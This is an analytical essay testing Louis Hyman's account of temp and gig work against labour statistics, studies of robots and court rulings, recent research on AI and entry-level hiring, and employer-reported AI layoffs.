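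But the platforms grew very fast, with their share of 1099 income rising sharply only after 2013. If nearly all of the 1.2 points came in the last three years, platforms added about 0.4 points a year, while other 1099 work had added an average of just over 0.1 points a year since 2000. By 2016 the platforms were probably the main source of new 1099 workers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they merely used an existing workforce.

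Hyman could reply that the drivers were insecure before they signed up. The small sums they earned suggest that they were supplementing a wage, like the Starbucks and Walmart workers he had mentioned. But people who supplement a wage are mostly traditional employees, so their insecurity is weak evidence that work was moving away from traditional employment. Baker suspected that driving had largely replaced other second jobs. If so, the apps changed how people earned extra money more than they changed the number of people who needed it.

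### The 1970s and 1980s

The Bureau's survey of alternative arrangements began only in 1995, so it cannot test Hyman's claim that companies turned away from secure employment in the 1970s and 1980s. If the workforce had already changed by 1995 and then stayed the same, the surveys would still show a flat line.

The tax records go back further and are Hyman's best statistical support. Katz and Krueger (2017) report that Schedule C filers rose from 8.7 percent of the workforce in 1979 to 12.3 percent in 1990. The share reached 16.5 percent in 2014, so almost half of the 35-year increase came in the first 11 years, long before smartphones. Temp agencies also grew early, from 1.0 percent of employment in 1990 to 1.8 percent in 2005, and their share barely changed in the decade when the apps appeared.

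This fits his timing well, but Schedule C is a crude measure of what he had in mind. A dentist with her own practice may file one, and so may a retired man who sells furniture. The form doesn't show whether a company once employed these people and then decided to stop. The figures also begin in 1979, several years after Hyman thinks executives started to change their minds.

### Jacobin's criticism and the effect on permanent staff

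Jacobin's reviewer used the new statistics to question how far temporary work had spread. He thought the real problems were low wages and poor benefits, which workers could fight with strikes and unions. He also thought Hyman's advice to stop tying security to a job was dangerous, because it could help companies that wrongly treated employees as contractors.

The doubt is fair, particularly about the book's statement that "all the new jobs are in the flexible economy". But the review wrongly describes the fall from 10.7 to 10.1 percent as a fall in independent contractors, when those figures cover all four alternative arrangements. It also wrongly says that Katz and Krueger's revision found essentially no change, when they found a rise of 1 to 2 percentage points.

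Hyman's argument that a few temps can make everyone else insecure needs a different test. If companies often carried out the threat to replace permanent staff, people would keep their jobs for less time.

Recent data on job tenure show little sign of this. *U.S. Job Tenure Rises to 4.1 Years, the First Increase Since 2012* (O'Bannon, 2026), an article in an accounting magazine, reports that the median American employee had been with the same employer for 4.1 years in January 2026, up from 3.9 years in 2024 and the same as in 2020 and 2022. Long careers with one employer also still exist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with employer* reports that 30 percent of these workers had stayed with their employer for ten years or more.

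Tenure is a poor measure of security because people stay in their jobs longer when they feel safe, but also when they are afraid to leave. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) notes that hiring and quitting slowed in 2025, so some of the recent increase may come from workers who could not find anything better. Hyman's permanent employee, who sits beside a temp and decides not to ask for a raise, would also stay and raise the average tenure. Wages would be a better test, especially a comparison of what permanent staff earn for the same job at companies with many temps and at companies with few.

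## Studies of cause: automation, employment law and AI

Counting temps and contractors doesn't show why companies use them. Two economic studies come closer to explaining this, but only David Autor's supports Hyman. Autor found that court rulings on dismissal explained about a fifth of the growth of temp agencies between 1973 and 1995, which is the kind of evidence about policy that the op-ed lacks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the parts of the United States most exposed to them. Companies have also hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of this AI caused.

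### The automation debate of the 2010s

In the op-ed, Hyman rejected the idea that the world had entered a "second machine age", the title of a 2014 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT. They argued that computers were doing for mental work what the steam engine had done for physical work. They expected great gains in wealth, but thought many workers would fall behind as employers found less use for their skills.

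In "The Future of Employment", circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. This became the most famous number in the debate. With machine-learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments to find which features of a job, such as a need for persuasion or nimble fingers, went with a low risk, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They counted any occupation above 70 percent as high risk.

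Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many jobs would disappear. They also scored whole occupations, although people with the same job title often do different tasks. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers did and estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

Radiology shows that a forecast about tasks can be wrong about jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) notes that ten years earlier the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. AI tools for reading scans are now common, but radiologists are still in short supply, because they also decide how urgent a case is, talk to other doctors and sign off on reports.

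Many prominent people thought automation was already reducing the demand for labor. City Journal's *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market?* quotes Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, calling this "one of the defining trends" of the previous 40 years. Some skeptics doubted that companies would adopt the machines so quickly. Issues (2018), a science policy magazine, pointed out that companies had already invested money in their existing ways of working. Others, notably at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to the unions, blamed stagnant wages on policy and workers' weak bargaining power. Hyman's op-ed belongs with this last group, though he had sounded quite different a few months earlier.

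In late 2017 Hyman and two other historians gave a congressional briefing on automation. According to Perspectives Daily (2017), he argued most forcefully of the three that the changes were unprecedented. He described a "great transition" as profound as the move from farming to industry, and wanted robots to take over factory and mine labor, which he said forced people to work like robots. He called for a 21st-century New Deal to protect freelancers. According to the report, he also said digital platforms had "spurred the growth of freelancing", whereas in the op-ed he wrote that such services were not creating the independent workforce. The wording is the reporter's, so it may overstate what Hyman said.

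### Fewer jobs or worse contracts

Most of this debate was about how many jobs machines would remove, while the op-ed is mainly about the contracts people work under. Suppose a factory with 100 employees installs robots and cuts 40 jobs. The remaining 60 employees have the same contracts as before. If a second factory instead moves all 100 of its employees to a temp agency, no jobs are lost, but all of them become less secure.

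Frey and Osborne were writing about automation, and Hyman about temp work. Robots could remove jobs even if Hyman is right that consultants promoted temp work. But he also claimed more generally that technology does not usually drive social change, and that claim covers automation as well as temp work.

### Robots and local employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the effect of robots in "Robots and Jobs", published in 2020. They compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They could not simply compare places that bought many robots with places that bought few, because factories may buy robots when wages are high or workers are scarce. Instead they calculated each area's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe:

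*exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of local employment × robots added per thousand workers in that industry in Europe)*

If European carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers, an American area with 20 percent of its workers in car manufacturing gets an exposure of 2 from that industry. An area with 2 percent gets 0.2. (The full measure also adjusts for each industry's growth.)

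One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by about 0.4 percentage points and its wages by about 0.8 percent, relative to other areas. Other places gained from cheaper goods, so the estimated national effects were smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42 percent. The most exposed areas had not been doing worse before 1990, which makes it less likely that an earlier decline explains the results.

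This is good evidence against dismissing technology as a cause in general. The study uses European data, which largely excludes the decisions of local American managers and reflects advances in robotics that were available to everyone. Hyman could reply that somebody still decided to buy each robot. But if every purchase counts as a decision and not as an effect of technology, no evidence could show that technology caused anything.

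The effect was also much smaller than the forecasts might suggest. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers in this period, which by these estimates eliminated about 400,000 jobs, or around 0.3 percent of employment. Responding to an earlier version in 2017, Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute argued that such losses were small and that policy had done far more to hold down wages. The study did not measure whether people who lost factory jobs moved into temp or contract work, so it neither supports nor contradicts most of Hyman's account of the gig economy.

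### Court rulings and the growth of temp agencies

Autor's study, "Outsourcing at Will" (2003), is about the kind of work Hyman had in mind. Under the American rule of employment at will, a company can normally dismiss an employee for any reason or none. From the 1970s, state courts made exceptions, and eventually 46 states had at least one. In 1980, for example, Michigan's supreme court held that a personnel manual promising dismissal only for good cause could bind an employer as an implied contract.

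Such rulings made it risky to dismiss employees, but a company could end a temp's assignment without dismissing anyone. State courts acted in different years, so Autor could compare the growth of temp agencies in states that had just adopted an exception with growth in states that had not. In an early version of the paper, he estimated that the implied-contract exception led to 14 to 22 percent more temp employment than the adopting states would otherwise have had. He concluded that the rulings had added about 500,000 outsourced workers by 2000.

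Hyman blamed policymakers without naming a law or ruling, and Autor provides one. But the example fits Hyman's argument awkwardly, because the judges were trying to make employees more secure, and some companies responded by using workers they could drop more easily. Autor's results suggest that some executives turned to temps because the courts had started to enforce job security, whereas Hyman says executives did so because they had stopped valuing it.

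About four-fifths of the growth remains unexplained, and consultants, foreign competition and computers could account for much of it. Autor also found that temp agencies grew faster in states where unions declined more slowly. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies turned to temps once unions were too weak to stop them. Perhaps employers facing strong unions had more reason to seek non-union workers.

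### Whether Uber needed the smartphone

Neither study covers Uber, where the case for technology as a cause looks strong. Uber depends on phones that can locate drivers and passengers, and on software that matches them within seconds. Hyman's comparison with telephoning for a temp in 1950 doesn't account for this dependence.

Hyman could have drawn a better answer from his own op-eds. In the 2018 one, he accepted that internet technologies had "certainly intensified" the change, but not that they had started it. In a 2019 op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, he added that a driver's real alternative was "flipping burgers or slinging lattes", and that Uber had expanded partly by flouting local regulations. So the phone may explain why people with too little money drive for Uber, while older decisions by employers explain why they have too little money. This defends the claim that Uber did not create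 insecurity, but it doesn't support the 2018 op-ed's title, because a technology that intensifies a disruption is one of its causes.

### Hyman's later views on law and AI

Hyman's 2019 op-ed was about Assembly Bill 5, a California proposal to strictly define who counts as an independent worker. He wrote that new laws might change the digital economy at its edges but "cannot stop the forces propelling it", just as no law could have held back the factories. In the 2018 op-ed, he had written that the nature of work "always remains a matter of social choice".

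The two statements are consistent only if the choice belongs to organized workers and not to legislatures. Hyman did argue something like this. He thought laws had followed the strikes of the 1930s, and that the New Deal protections remained law but stopped mattering once workers lost their power. But in 2018 he had also listed universal basic income and worker reclassification among the possible ways forward, and both need legislation. Autor's study is also a problem for him, since legal rulings measurably changed how companies hired, though not in the way the judges wanted.

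ChatGPT made Hyman more hopeful. In his 2023 essay *It's Not the End of Work. It's the End of Boring Work*, he predicted that ChatGPT would remove the tedious parts of office jobs and leave people with more interesting work. He had found it useless for interpreting the causes of World War I but very good at writing code to analyze his data. He suggested that a clerk at a medical supply company could let it track orders in a spreadsheet and spend the time saved finding out why a batch of medicine had gone missing.

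Hyman made the same argument about AI that he had made about cottage weavers. He wrote that conveyor belts were nothing new when Henry Ford installed them, and that Ford's real breakthrough was in how he organized the workers. Companies would likewise have to reorganize before AI made them more productive, which might take a generation or two. Hyman admitted that "some shortsighted corporations" would rather do the same work with fewer people, but he suspected that most successful ones would give their staff harder problems to solve. He gave little reason for this beyond the profits he expected it to bring. The prediction is surprising because his book *Temp* describes executives treating permanent staff as a cost to reduce.

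By 2026 Hyman was less confident. In an interview that year, he still held that technology does not determine the outcome but warned that AI may displace college graduates.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on that question comes from Brynjolfsson, co-author of *The Second Machine Age* and now at Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

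Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job loss.

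Companies had hired fewer young people for these jobs but had not dismissed more of them. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect that pattern if AI were responsible.

But the result weakens when the researchers allow for education. The gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed is about 18 percentage points for young workers. It falls to 9 points after they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Companies may have hired fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may mainly affect graduate jobs, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect. Brynjolfsson,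 Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement* that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused, and that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

Critics think the trouble in AI-exposed jobs started too early for AI to be the main cause. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely people in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. The risk in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterward. The rise closely followed interest rates. ChatGPT's release seems to have a large effect when the statistical model omits interest rates, but almost none when it includes them.

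Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had already argued in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that interest rates explained the drop in entry-level hiring poorly. Their newer data strengthen that argument, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The two groups also use different measures. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the claims data would largely miss a fall in entry-level hiring. Frank and colleagues tried to address this with more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, and found that graduates from 2021 onward were entering exposed jobs at lower rates, with the decline starting before ChatGPT. But those job records stop in December 2024, so they don't cover the widening since then. Both groups could be partly right, with higher interest rates starting the decline and AI prolonging it.

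If AI were shutting many graduates out of work altogether, unemployment among recent graduates should have risen in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. This does not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed. Hyman's concern about the quality of jobs applies to that graduate, but the problem would not appear in unemployment figures or a count of contractors.

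### AI as a reason for layoffs

Companies increasingly say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, recorded 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026. Employers attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than 16 times October's figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the count. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of all announced cuts but fewer than one for every thousand American workers.

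Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that these figures record the reasons employers give. Employers have reasons to mention AI. "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear," the management scholar Peter Cappelli says in CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear*. Sometimes a company cuts staff in one product area to pay for AI in another, without using AI to do the work of the people it cut. In *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, Tangermann (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of surveyed executives said AI had had no impact on employment.

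This suspicion is easy to believe given Hyman's history, which describes executives who cut permanent staff because investors reward them for it. AI would give such executives a respectable explanation. But not all of the announcements look like excuses. Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to reduce its product supply staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, according to CFi.CN. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers are now tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done. Total announced cuts were also down 41 percent on the previous year, so AI accounted for a larger share of a much smaller total.

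*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, Economic Policy Institute, 2024) makes the closest recent argument to Hyman's. Bivens and Zipperer say that deliberate policy decisions held down most workers' wages and that technology had little to do with it. Unlike Hyman in the op-ed, they name specific changes, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They conclude that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

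Their argument is based on what happened to wages in past decades, so AI's effects could still be different. People who already have jobs also benefit most from bargaining power. A union can resist layoffs or negotiate over how a company uses AI, but if AI's main effect is that companies hire fewer beginners, the union would also have to bargain over hiring, on behalf of people who are not yet members.
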